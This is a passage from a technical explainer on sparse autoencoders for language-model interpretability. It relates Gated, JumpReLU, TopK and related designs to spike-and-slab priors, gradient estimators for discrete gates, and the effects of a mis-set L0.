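Suppose a single feature gives the observation y = 5, the noise variance is 1, and we hold the magnitude at 4.5. The reconstruction loss is 0.125 if the gate is open and 12.5 if it is closed. If the gate is open with probability γ, the average loss is 12.5 − 12.375γ. Its slope in γ is about −12.4, so opening the gate more often sharply reduces the average loss. But once a gate is sampled, the loss is fixed at one of the two values, so its slope in γ is zero.

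For a linear dictionary, there is no need to sample at all. If Q treats the features as independent and the columns have length one, the expected squared error is exactly

‖x − b − Σγ_iμ_iw_i‖² + Σ[γ_i(μ_i² + ν_i²) − γ_i²μ_i²].

The first part is the error of the average reconstruction, and the second is the variance of the strengths. Both are smooth in γ. Sampling is necessary when the decoder is a nonlinear network, as in both models described below, or when the loss depends on how the rest of a language model responds to the reconstruction.

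### Estimating the slope

The *score-function* estimator, also known as REINFORCE, multiplies the loss on each sample by the slope of that sample's log probability. It is unbiased even if the loss isn't differentiable, but its variance is high. At γ = 0.9 in the example, nine samples in ten give a slope of +0.14, which points the wrong way, and the tenth gives −125. Subtracting a suitable baseline from the loss would remove this variance for a single gate. With thousands of gates, each gate's estimate also includes the effects of all the other gates on the loss. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) notes that the usual ways to reduce the variance need an auxiliary model or several evaluations of the network.

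The *Concrete* relaxation, which two groups published in 2016 and which also goes by the name *Gumbel-Softmax*, replaces the gate by a number between 0 and 1:

h = sigmoid((a + log u − log(1 − u))/T).

Here a is the log odds log(γ/(1 − γ)), and T is a *temperature*. At every temperature, h exceeds 1/2 with probability γ. As T approaches zero, h approaches a gate that is either 0 or 1, and its slope approaches zero nearly everywhere, except in rare steep sections. A higher temperature therefore makes the slopes less variable, but it also moves the training problem further from the intended one. Because h is never exactly zero, every feature is at least slightly present on every input during training.

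A *straight-through* estimator uses the sampled 0 or 1 in the forward pass but computes the slope as if the gate were a continuous quantity equal to γ. It gives exact zeros and has low variance, but it is biased because it uses the local slope at h = 0 or h = 1, which can differ greatly from the effect of switching the gate. If the magnitude in the example is 8, an overshoot, opening the gate still lowers the loss from 12.5 to 4.5, so the true slope is −8. At γ = 0.9, the straight-through slope averages +17.6, so training would close a gate that it should open.

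The table compares single-sample estimates in the original example at γ = 0.9. The "scaled sigmoid" is the relaxation sigmoid(c(u − 1 + γ)), which Tonolini and colleagues use.

| Estimator | Average slope (true value −12.4) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Score function, no baseline | −12.4 | 38 |
| Concrete, T = 0.5 | −10.2 | 20 |
| Straight-through | −4.3 | 6 |
| Scaled sigmoid, c = 50 | −12.2 | 36 |
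| Scaled sigmoid, c = 200 | −12.4 | 75 |

The scaled sigmoid has little bias here, but its slope is negligible except at the few values of u close to the threshold. Fallah and Rozell likewise write that relaxations of this kind can lead to poor gradient estimates. Their method soft-thresholds a sample from a Laplace or Gaussian distribution, which gives exact zeros. They prove that a thresholded Laplace sample follows a spike-and-slab distribution. For a Laplace distribution centred on zero with scale s and a threshold t, the probability of presence is e^(−t/s), so ρ = 0.01 corresponds to a threshold of 4.6s.

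### The hard-concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues wanted exact zeros and a usable slope at once. They stretch the Concrete variable from the interval (0, 1) to a slightly wider one (l, r), with l below 0 and r above 1, then cut off whatever falls outside:

h = min(1, max(0, l + (r − l) · sigmoid((a + log u − log(1 − u))/T))).

Everything below zero collapses into a point mass at 0, and everything above one into a point mass at 1. The probability of a non-zero gate has a simple formula,

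P(h ≠ 0) = sigmoid(a − T log(−l/r)).

The expected L0 is the sum of the probabilities that each gate is nonzero. It is smooth in the gate parameter a, so gradient descent can minimise it directly. Louizos and colleagues applied these gates to a network's weights, and pointed out that the objective with true 0-or-1 gates is a special case of a variational bound with a spike-and-slab prior. For feature activations, an encoder would output a separate value of a for each feature on each input.

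With the illustrative values l = −0.1, r = 1.1 and T = 0.5, setting a = 0 gives a gate that is exactly 0 on 23% of draws, exactly 1 on another 23%, and in between on the rest. For rare features, most non-zero gates are fractional. If the probability of a non-zero gate is 1%, only 9% of the non-zero gates equal 1. An open gate therefore usually scales the magnitude down, which blurs the distinction between gate and magnitude. The slopes are correct for the relaxed gate but biased for a gate that is either open or closed. Their variance depends on the temperature, as with the Concrete relaxation.

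After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and use the fixed gate min(1, max(0, l + (r − l) · sigmoid(a))). In the same illustration, this gate is zero whenever P(h ≠ 0) is below 23%, so a gate that is off after training may have been open on nearly a quarter of the draws during training.

Some methods combine two estimators. *DPMA* (Irureta, Imaz and colleagues, 2026) compresses language models made of many subnetworks, or "experts", by learning which ones to keep. It first trains hard-concrete gates with a penalty that holds the expected number of experts at a target. Meeting the target in expectation doesn't guarantee a clean selection, so the method then keeps exactly the target number and continues training with a straight-through estimator. The gates are the same for every input, which makes the problem easier than setting them separately for each token.

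### Variational Sparse Coding

Tonolini and colleagues built the first of these models to use a spike-and-slab distribution for both the encoder's output and the prior. The encoder has one hidden layer of 1,000 to 3,000 units and outputs γ, μ and ν for every latent. The decoder is a similar network, so a latent's effect can depend on which others are active, and a latent is not a direction in the input space.

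The model also learns its prior. It learns 20 artificial inputs and runs them through the encoder, which gives 20 spike-and-slab distributions. A second network selects one of these as the prior for each real input. A further penalty pulls the average gate probability of the selected prior towards a target α, which replaces the fixed ρ. Strictly, a prior shouldn't depend on the input. Using an equal mixture of the 20 distributions instead gives a valid bound that is at most log 20, or 3.0 nats, lower per input.

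Tonolini and colleagues tested the model on drawings of smiling faces. Four attributes (eyes, mouth, hat and bow tie) each appear in a drawing with probability 1/2. Three to six continuous variables, such as position and width, control each attribute, for a total of 18 variables. They trained the model on 60,000 drawings and measured the correlation between every true variable and every latent on 20,000 more.

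With α = 0.01, 40 of the model's 60 latents were inactive on every drawing. The other 20 fell into groups that mostly matched the four attributes. A β-VAE, which has Gaussian latents and an adjustable weight β on the divergence, spread the same information over many latents, which correlated more weakly with the true variables. Tonolini and colleagues chose the β that gave the clearest correlations, so the comparison was reasonably fair. When they gave both models 18 latents, the β-VAE's latents also correlated appreciably with the true variables, although less cleanly.

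The experiment supports using gates when features are absent from some inputs, but α was not a realistic estimate of how often features appear. A drawing contains nine of the 18 variables on average, while α = 0.01 implies 0.6 active latents out of 60. Tonolini and colleagues set it low on purpose, to switch off latents that the model didn't need. They don't report testing whether a latent with γ = 0.7 is present 70% of the time.

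On clothing photographs and phone accelerometer data, the bound was similar to a β-VAE's and fell as α decreased. Based on the average γ for each class, T-shirts shared most of their latents with shirts but few with trousers.

### vsPAIR and gates that ignore the input

Solomon and colleagues use a simpler version of this model for *inverse problems*, such as recovering a CT image from X-ray measurements. Their vsPAIR has a spike-and-slab VAE for the images, an ordinary VAE for the measurements, and a third network that maps the measurement encoder's output to γ, μ and ν for the image. The prior has a standard normal slab and one learned ρ for all latents. They use a straight-through estimator for the gates, which takes its slope from the scaled sigmoid.

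In one test, the models had to restore ten 5 × 5 patches removed from images of handwritten digits. The table gives the mean squared error on 6,000 test images.

| Model | Image latents | Average number active | Error, one sample | Error, mean of 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, deterministic | 32 | 32 | 0.0576 | – |
| Paired, Gaussian | 32 | 32 | 0.0661 | 0.0539 |
| Spike-and-slab, unpaired | 784 | 24 | 0.0841 | 0.0685 |
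| vsPAIR | 784 | 39 | 0.0762 | 0.0643 |

The sparse models restored the digits less accurately than the Gaussian one with a similar number of active latents, and their uncertainty estimates were no better. In all three probabilistic models, the variance between samples was roughly a tenth of the actual error, and its correlation with the error was between 0.55 and 0.67. Pairing made the gates more consistent across samples. On an average image, 11.5 latents were active in all 30 samples with vsPAIR, compared with 2.6 in the unpaired model.

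A more basic problem in the CT experiment is that the predicted gates hardly depended on the measurement. The standard deviation of γ across test images, averaged over the latents, was only 0.008, compared with 0.178 for μ. Most latents had a γ near 0.3 and a smaller group had one near 1, whatever the image. On average, 1,383 of the 4,096 latents were active. If about 220 latents had γ = 1 and the rest had 0.3, sampling each gate independently would produce this average with a standard deviation of 29, close to the 32 that Solomon and colleagues report.

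A heat-flow experiment gave the same result, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 for γ. A gate like this selects a set of useful latents once and adds random noise to the others, so it doesn't describe whether a property applies to an input. Solomon and colleagues suspect the cause is their simplification of Variational Sparse Coding, which dropped the input-dependent prior and the special start to training described below, but they didn't restore either one to test this.

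A spike-and-slab encoder can satisfy its training objective and produce many exact zeros without using the gates for what they are meant to represent. Checking how much γ varies between inputs takes little compute and can detect this.

### Unused latents and the choice of ρ

Ordinary VAEs often leave some latents unused, because a latent whose encoder always outputs the prior adds nothing to the KL divergence. Tonolini and colleagues describe a different failure in spike-and-slab models with a small α, where a few latents are active on almost every input and the others on almost none. The divergence does little to prevent this. With ρ = 0.01, each feature the encoder marks as certainly present adds 4.6 nats, whether the same ten features are active on every input or a different ten each time. Learning a separate ρ for each feature reduces the penalty further, because a feature that is always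 present then has ρ = 1 and its gate adds nothing to the divergence.

Learning is also slow, because a sample provides no information about a feature's magnitude when the gate is closed. With γ = 0.01, the gate is open in only one sample in a hundred, and early in training, opening it more often would not help because the feature's direction is still poor.

Tonolini and colleagues address this by training the gates first. They initially fix every slab of the encoder at a standard normal distribution, so the model can store information only in which gates are open. This forces different inputs to activate different latents. They then phase in the learned means and standard deviations. For the smiling faces, the first stage took 50,000 of the 200,000 training steps and the transition took another 10,000. During training they also raised the sharpness c of the relaxed gate from 50 to 200. This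 matters for rare features because at c = 50 a gate with γ = 0 still averages 0.014, which is larger than a ρ of 0.01.

Instead of fixing ρ, one can learn it with the other parameters. The divergence is smallest when ρ equals the average γ, as in the M-step of variational EM. A Beta prior on ρ can favour sparsity, but its effect can be small. For the CT images, Solomon and colleagues chose Beta(1, 64), whose mean of 0.015 would imply about 63 active latents instead of 1,383. In the objective, this prior acts like 63 closed gates added to the 4,096 real ones. If the prior and the divergence have equal weight, the best value of ρ is about 1,383/4,159 = 0.33, compared with 0.34 without the prior.

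The weight on the divergence also affects how sparse the codes are. Solomon and colleagues varied it from 0.001 to 1 and got sharp images but non-sparse codes at the low end, and sparse codes but blurry images at the high end. Their reconstruction loss assumes a noise variance σ² of 1, and multiplying the divergence by a weight w has the same effect as changing that variance to w. Since σ² determines how much evidence a given error provides, a value of ρ can be interpreted only together with the weight.

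### The amortisation gap

An encoder trained on this bound can fall short of the exact posterior for two reasons. First, the form of Q limits how closely it can match the posterior. If the encoder outputs one γ per feature, it treats the gates as independent and, like variational EM, poorly approximates a posterior with several separate peaks. Second, a single pass may not find even the best Q of this form. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the objective at the encoder's output and at the best Q of this form for that input.

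The same idea applies to an ordinary SAE, which outputs one code instead of a distribution. Mencattini and colleagues define an SAE as an amortised solution to the sparse coding problem. The gap is then zero only if the encoder is flexible and well trained enough to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the standard encoder, a linear layer followed by a nonlinearity, must get some codes wrong. They consider n features in d dimensions, with n > d and up to K features present at once, where K is at least 2. They also assume that the feature directions are spread out well enough for an ideal method to recover every code. The encoder still fails because its n outputs all depend on the same d numbers.

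The triangle of three directions shows the difficulty. With non-negative strengths and at most two features present, every vector in the plane has exactly one code. Writing x₁ and x₂ for the two entries of the activation vector, the strength of feature 1 is

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + |x₂|/√3).

When features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, this correctly gives 1, where the dot-product encoder gave 1/2. No choice of weights and bias would fix that encoder, because the right weight on x₂ depends on which other feature is active. It is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. One hidden layer is enough here, since |x₂| = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂).

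Overlap alone doesn't cause the gap, because an encoder can learn weights other than the dictionary's columns. In the example with x − b = 5w₁ and an inner product of 0.8, the dot products with those columns are 5 and 4. Combining them linearly can give exactly 5 and 0, but this raises the noise variance from 1 to 2.8. This works because there are no more features than dimensions. In superposition there are more, so no linear map can separate all the features at once.

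Even a single feature can require more than one linear layer if the encoder has to output a probability. With a zero-mean Gaussian slab, the log odds of presence were 0.45y² − 5.75, which is quadratic in y, but a linear layer followed by a sigmoid can only produce log odds that are linear in y.

O'Neill and colleagues' theorem is about the worst case and doesn't give the size of the gap on real data. They note that it is consistent with earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can recover codes from particular distributions, because the theorem covers all codes with up to K features.

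To measure the effect, they generated data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with exactly three features present in each example and normally distributed strengths. This is a spike-and-slab model with a fixed number of open gates. They separated the quality of the dictionary from the quality of the codes, which SAE training mixes together. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, networks with a hidden layer overtook the SAE encoder after enough computation. Across their experiments, better inference improved the codes substantially with little extra computation. They also trained models on activations from GPT-2, an older language model, and found that the more flexible encoders gave more interpretable features.

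Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger method might extract features the network cannot access. This last finding of higher interpretability is some evidence against that, though a feature could be easy for people to understand and still play no part in the network's computation.

There is also a compromise that keeps the SAE's dictionary but discards its encoder after training, then searches for the best code for each input. O'Neill and colleagues call this *inference-time optimisation*. It can't repair errors in the dictionary that a poor encoder caused during training, and it gives up the speed of a single pass. An encoder's γ and μ could likewise serve as the starting point for a few rounds of variational updates, which would restore some of the competition between overlapping features. (VAEase and the Gaussian variational SAEs trained on language models keep to a single pass.)

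## Which sparse autoencoders already behave as if they had such a prior?

A standard SAE makes two decisions with one number. If the encoder's output for a feature is positive, the feature counts as present, and the size of the output is its strength. A spike-and-slab prior separates these decisions, and several SAE designs published since 2024 do so too. They all start from *pre-activations*, the encoder's outputs before any nonlinearity,

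a = W_e(x − b) + b_e,

and differ in how they turn them into presence and strength.

### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give each feature a gate and a magnitude:

h_i = 1 if u_i·(x − b) + c_i > 0, and 0 otherwise,

s_i = ReLU(v_i·(x − b) + d_i),

z_i = h_i s_i.

This has the same product form as the prior's z = hs, except that the encoder computes the gate from the input instead of drawing it at random. The weight vectors u_i and v_i point in the same direction and differ only in length, so each feature needs only two more parameters than in a standard SAE.

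The gate is a step function, so the reconstruction loss can't train it directly. The training loss therefore has three parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(a_i) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖².

Here a_i is the gate's pre-activation, u_i·(x − b) + c_i. The L1 penalty applies only to the gates. The third part, the *auxiliary loss*, trains the positive gate pre-activations to reconstruct the input on their own, so the gates learn to detect useful features. This second reconstruction, x̂_gate, uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which keeps the penalised path from changing the dictionary.

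For a single non-negative feature with y = w·(x − b), the last two parts are smallest when the gate's pre-activation is y − λ/2. This is the soft threshold from the L1 penalty, but here it only determines whether the gate opens. The magnitude path can return y unchanged, so an observation of 5 keeps a strength of 5, where soft thresholding gave 1.43. A Gated SAE therefore uses a Laplace prior to detect features and almost no prior to estimate their strengths.

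Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage by the average of ‖x̂‖² divided by the average of x̂·x. An SAE that shrank every activation vector to 80% of its original length would score 0.8. On a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B, Gated SAEs scored about 1, while standard SAEs scored below 1 and their scores fell as λ increased. At many of the sites tested, Gated SAEs needed half as many active features for the same reconstruction quality, even though the standard SAEs had 50% larger dictionaries to equalise training compute.

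Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard SAE's directions and learned new scales and offsets for its strengths, the shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap remained. The L1 penalty apparently also made the standard SAE learn worse directions.

Giving the gate and magnitude completely separate weights made the results slightly worse. Sharing weights may do no harm because, in the spike-and-slab posterior for a single feature, the probability that the feature is present and its expected strength both depend on the input through the same number, y.

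Human raters found the features of the two designs about equally interpretable. They scored each of 342 features for whether it was interpretable: 0 (no), 1 (maybe) or 2 (yes). Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

### JumpReLU SAEs

Because the two paths share a direction, a Gated SAE is equivalent to a single encoder with a different activation function,

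JumpReLU(a_i) = a_i if a_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold θ_i is positive, and each feature has its own. An activation above the threshold passes through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train this encoder with an L0 penalty instead of the Gated SAE's three-part loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features).

This has the form of the L0 objective derived earlier from a spike-and-slab prior with a very wide slab.

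A small change in θ_i usually leaves the set of active features unchanged, so the loss on one input gives the threshold no slope to follow. The *average* loss over all inputs does have a slope, because raising the threshold always switches off the few inputs just above it. This slope is

(E[2θ_i w_i·(x − x̂) | a_i = θ_i] − λ) p_i(θ_i),

where the average is over inputs whose pre-activation lies exactly at the threshold, and p_i(θ_i) is the density of pre-activations there. Each input that drops out makes the reconstruction worse by the first term and saves λ.

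To estimate this slope from a batch, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through method. They replace the derivatives with respect to θ_i by *pseudo-derivatives*,

−(θ_i/ε) K((a_i − θ_i)/ε) for the activation,

−(1/ε) K((a_i − θ_i)/ε) for the count of active features,

where K is 1 between −1/2 and 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. Only inputs within ε/2 of the threshold then affect it. The width ε, called the *bandwidth*, is 0.001 for activation vectors scaled to a mean squared length of 1. If the density at the threshold is 1, about four inputs in a batch of 4,096 fall inside the window. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier, and a wider one makes it more biased.

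Unlike the sampled gates in the previous section, these gates involve no random draws. The variation between inputs smooths out the jump.

In the single-feature example, reconstructing an input at the threshold lowers the loss by θ², so training should settle at θ = √λ. With ρ = 0.01 and σ² = 1, the derived penalty of 9.2 gives a threshold of 3.03, the cut-off we found earlier for a very wide slab. The feature's frequency affects this threshold only through λ, because reproducing noise in x lowers the loss just as reproducing signal does.

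The result is different if the interference comes from other features that the decoder already accounts for. Activating the feature then lowers the expected reconstruction loss only if its expected true strength is more than half the pre-activation. If the interference is Gaussian with variance 1 and the slab variance is 9, the best threshold is 2.82 for ρ = 0.1, 3.64 for ρ = 0.01 and 4.29 for ρ = 0.001, even with a penalty close to zero. These thresholds are close to the even-odds cut-offs of 2.73, 3.57 and 4.23. A separate threshold for each feature can therefore adapt to how rare the feature is, even though all features share one λ.

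Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK (described next) SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They trained each SAE with about 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens, covering three places in each of three layers. They then replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. At any given L0, JumpReLU did consistently better than Gated and as well as or slightly better than TopK.

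Several other results separate the designs less clearly:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Features active on over 10% of tokens | More with JumpReLU and TopK than with Gated, but always under 0.06% of the dictionary |
| Features active on under one token in 10 million | Few with JumpReLU and TopK; around 40% at layer 20 with the original Gated loss |
| Human ratings of 405 features | Similar for all three |
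| A language model's predictions of activations from written explanations, 1,000 features per SAE | Slightly better for JumpReLU than for Gated |

Fewer than 80 of the 131,000 features (under 0.06%) were active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be less interpretable. The spike-and-slab prior permits such features if each feature has its own ρ_i, but a single small ρ makes them practically impossible.

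### Fixing the number of active features

A *TopK* SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations, sets the rest to zero, and trains only on the reconstruction loss, with no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues fixed the decoder and the set of active features, then searched for the feature strengths that gave the best reconstruction. For standard SAEs, the best strengths were higher on average than the encoder's. For TopK, they were closer to the encoder's and not higher on average. As with the Gated SAE, correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between the standard design and the new one.

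A TopK SAE behaves as if exactly k gates were open on every input, which independent gates would rarely produce. In the earlier example of 10,000 features with ρ = 0.01, exactly 100 are present on only 4% of inputs. Setting k = 100 would still cause only a small error, leaving out about four present features and including about four absent ones on an average input. If ρ itself varied from input to input with a Beta(1, 99) distribution, both figures would rise to about 37. The error from a fixed count therefore depends mostly on how much tokens vary in complexity. Gao and colleagues call the fixed count "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to constrain the average L0.

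*BatchTopK* SAEs behave as if they had a spike-and-slab prior. They keep the Bk largest pre-activations across a batch of B inputs, so the number of active features can vary between inputs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity, but doesn't test interpretability directly. After training, a single threshold θ shared by all features replaces the ranking, which turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE. An input's features then no longer depend on the other inputs in its batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

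Lubana and colleagues derive the prior that BatchTopK implies. Under this prior, the number of active features is drawn independently for each input, and every set of that many features is equally likely to be the active one. If the number had a binomial distribution, this would be the gate part of a spike-and-slab prior with one ρ for all features. A feature's encoder bias can raise its effective cut-off, but the bias also lowers the feature's strength by the same amount, which brings back shrinkage.

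According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), a major drawback of JumpReLU's penalty is that nobody can set the sparsity directly, so reaching a particular L0 takes costly tuning. But *Jumping Ahead* already includes a version with a target T for the number of active features N:

λ(N/T − 1)².

SAEs trained this way ended close to their targets, but the formula doesn't correspond to independent gates. With independent gates and ρ below 1/2, each additional active feature would increase the penalty by the same amount. Under this formula, activating one more feature changes the penalty by λ(2(N − T) + 1)/T², which is negative when N is below the target.

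### Features with both signs

All these designs normally give non-negative strengths. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) allows both signs, so one feature can cover "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". The gate's pre-activation is a scaled and shifted version of the dot product w_i·(x − b). The feature is positive if this number is above δ⁺, negative if it is below −δ⁻, and exactly zero in between. A separate path sets the magnitude, and the training loss is a two-sided version of the Gated SAE's. The corresponding prior has the same spike as before, but its slab extends in both directions.

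They compared a sign-aware SAE of 16,384 features with a Gated SAE of 32,768, at three places in the middle of Pythia-1B and of SmolLM3-3B. In three of the six cases, the smaller SAE reconstructed the activations at least as well across the whole range of L0 that both covered. In the other three, its R², the share of variance explained, was lower by at most 0.025. At an L0 of 64, the fraction of features that never activated was lower in the smaller SAE by 0.35 to 0.82. Some of this drop may come from halving the dictionary, since a smaller dictionary has fewer features to leave unused.

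Without the auxiliary loss, 98% of features never activated. Separate positive and negative scales made almost no difference, so Wieciech and colleagues recommend using the same settings for both signs. In some runs, a full-width sign-aware SAE failed to reconstruct one SmolLM3-3B site. Starting with small thresholds and resetting those of unused features prevented this.

There is weaker evidence that the two signs of a feature have opposite meanings. Depending on the site and the width, between 4% and 77% of features had enough activations of each sign to calibrate both sides. But raters in a blinded audit could rarely name an opposition between the two sides, and this was also true of the baselines. Many signed features may therefore combine two unrelated properties that happen to lie in opposite directions, like the antipodal pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. An open gate would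 then mean that one of the two properties is present, and the sign would indicate which. In steering experiments, however, pushing a single signed feature up or down changed the model's behaviour in both directions, which a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative features didn't do.

Allowing negative strengths also makes the triangle of three directions ambiguous again. When features 1 and 2 are active together, a signed code can explain them as feature 3 alone at strength −1, which is sparser than the true explanation but incorrect.

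### What the open releases use

The main public collections of SAEs use these newer designs. Gao and colleagues released TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small. Gemma Scope, a 2024 collection that covers every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models, relies mostly on JumpReLU. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses JumpReLU in its SAEs for three Qwen3 models, citing its reconstruction quality and the success of Gemma Scope. The dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B have about 16,000 and 65,000 features, with target L0 values of 80 and 160.

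### How far the correspondence goes

The table matches each design to its nearest prior.

| Design | When a feature is active | Active features per input | Nearest prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Pre-activation above zero | Varies | Exponential, with no spike |
| Gated | Gate above zero | Varies | Laplace for detection, nearly flat for strength |
| JumpReLU | Above the feature's own threshold | Varies | One ρ in the penalty, very wide slab |
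| TopK | Among the k largest | Exactly k | Exactly k open gates, very wide slab |
| BatchTopK | Among the largest in the batch | Varies around k | One ρ for all features, very wide slab |
| Sign-aware gated | Outside the zone around zero | Varies | As for Gated, with both signs |

JumpReLU with a plain L0 penalty comes closest, but turning its penalty into an inclusion probability requires a noise variance:

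ρ = 1/(1 + exp(λ/2σ²)).

A penalty of λ = 9.2 gives ρ = 0.01 if σ² = 1, but 0.09 if σ² = 2 and 0.0001 if σ² = 1/2. An SAE has no parameter for σ², so one trained SAE is compatible with any ρ below 1/2. We could estimate σ² from the reconstruction error and then check whether the implied ρ matches the SAE's actual sparsity. With 131,072 features and an L0 of 100, the average ρ is 0.00076, so λ should be about 14 times σ². If the ratio of λ to σ² were very different, the loss and the learned features couldn't both fit the same simple prior.

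The encoder is a larger departure because it applies a threshold to a linear function of the input, so a gate can't respond to whether another feature has already explained the evidence. With the earlier pair of directions, whose inner product is 0.8, the vectors 5w₁ and 4w₂ both have a dot product of 4 with w₂. The exact probability that feature 2 is active is 0.02 for 5w₁ and 0.77 for 4w₂, but a gate that uses this dot product must be open for both or closed for both.

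Learned weights can fix this case, but not every case under superposition. TopK adds a form of competition, but it depends only on size. Suppose features 1 and 3 are present with strengths 5 and 3, and w₃ is perpendicular to the other two directions. The dot products are 5, 4 and 3, so an encoder that uses them with k = 2 selects features 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 3.

In their Gated SAE work, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried inference-time optimisation, in which a greedy algorithm chooses each feature based on what the previous choices left unexplained. This outperformed the Gated encoder, but by much less than it outperformed the standard encoder. Some of the benefit of separating gates from magnitudes therefore comes from better inference, although the encoder is still linear.

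None of these encoders outputs a probability of presence. Each gate is either open or closed, and the distance from a pre-activation to its threshold is not a calibrated measure of confidence. In the earlier example, a JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 3.03 would mark an observation of 3.4 as active, although the probability of presence, γ, is only 0.37.

These designs also resemble a spike-and-slab model mostly by coincidence, because they were chosen for engineering reasons. The Gated design is meant to remove the L1 penalty's bias and borrows its form from gated linear units, a standard neural network component. TopK makes sparsity easy to set, and JumpReLU takes its activation function from work on adversarial attacks. *Jumping Ahead* comes closest to a direct link by citing Louizos and colleagues, whose L0 method for weights is related to a spike-and-slab prior, but it cites the method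 only as another way to optimise an average L0 loss. The success of these designs therefore supports separating whether a feature is present from how strongly it is active, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the prior, such as independent gates or a particular slab.

### What a wrong L0 does to the features

If L0 stands in for a belief about how many features are present, it can be wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tests what happens when it is. The synthetic data come from a spike-and-slab model with correlated gates. Each feature is present or absent, and present ones have a Gaussian strength cut off at zero. The feature directions are perpendicular, so the SAE's task should be easy.

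In the smallest experiment, five features are each present on 40% of inputs, so an input has two on average. Feature 0 tends to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its directions for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0. In a version where feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, the component was negative. In a language model, this could give the direction for French poetry a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

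A simpler case shows why mixing features can lower the reconstruction loss. Suppose two perpendicular features have strength 1, and the second accompanies the first on half of its inputs. The SAE may use only one feature per input, with no offset. If it uses the correct direction for the first feature, it misses the second on half of the inputs, for an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting the direction 32 degrees towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.19, but the tilted direction corresponds to neither feature.

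The same thing happened with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error. At an L0 of 18, which was too high, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its directions were still correct. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it to 11 during training recovered the true features, while starting too low left many of the learned features wrong.

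This finding also weakens the earlier comparisons between designs, because they rank SAEs by reconstruction quality at a given L0. If that L0 is below the true value, a perfect SAE would reconstruct the activations less well than one that mixes features. The comparisons still show which designs reconstruct best with few active features, but better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more accurate dictionary.

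A penalty is less rigid than a fixed count. In the single-feature example, halving the assumed ρ from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the L0 penalty from 9.2 to 10.6 and the cut-off from 3.03 to 3.25. For a feature with strengths around 5, this lowers the share of occurrences detected from 96% to 94%. Halving k, by contrast, removes half the active features however strong the evidence for them is. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the synthetic data, the L0 similarly stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalties. They credit the training method, which they took from Anthropic, but the prior suggests that a penalty should have some of this stability anyway when features are strong compared with the noise.

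The true L0 is unknown for real language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of it. Mixed directions share components, so they tend to overlap. This overlap, measured as the average absolute inner product between dictionary columns, was lowest at the true L0 in the synthetic data. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on a benchmark of over 100 tasks that tests whether a few SAE features can predict a known property of the text.

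They don't treat 200 as a precise estimate. In one Gemma layer the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0 values, so this measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one. But many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models. The experiments on Gated SAEs give weak independent evidence that a higher L0 can be better. When the greedy search could use only ten features, it did better with a dictionary trained at an L0 of around 100 than with one trained at an L0 of ten.

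A single L0 may also be too low for some features and too high for others. On Gemma-2-2b, most directions seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but some were much more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on the prediction tasks when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU can set a separate threshold for each feature, much as a spike-and-slab prior can give each feature its own ρ_i.

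## What happened when sparse autoencoders for language models were made probabilistic?

Unlike the SAEs in the previous section, a VAE represents uncertainty about each code. Two groups have combined the designs and trained the result on language-model activations. Both gave every latent a standard normal prior instead of a spike-and-slab one. One group reported sparser codes and better reconstruction, but the other found that sampling ruined the reconstruction.

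### A Gaussian latent has no state for "absent"

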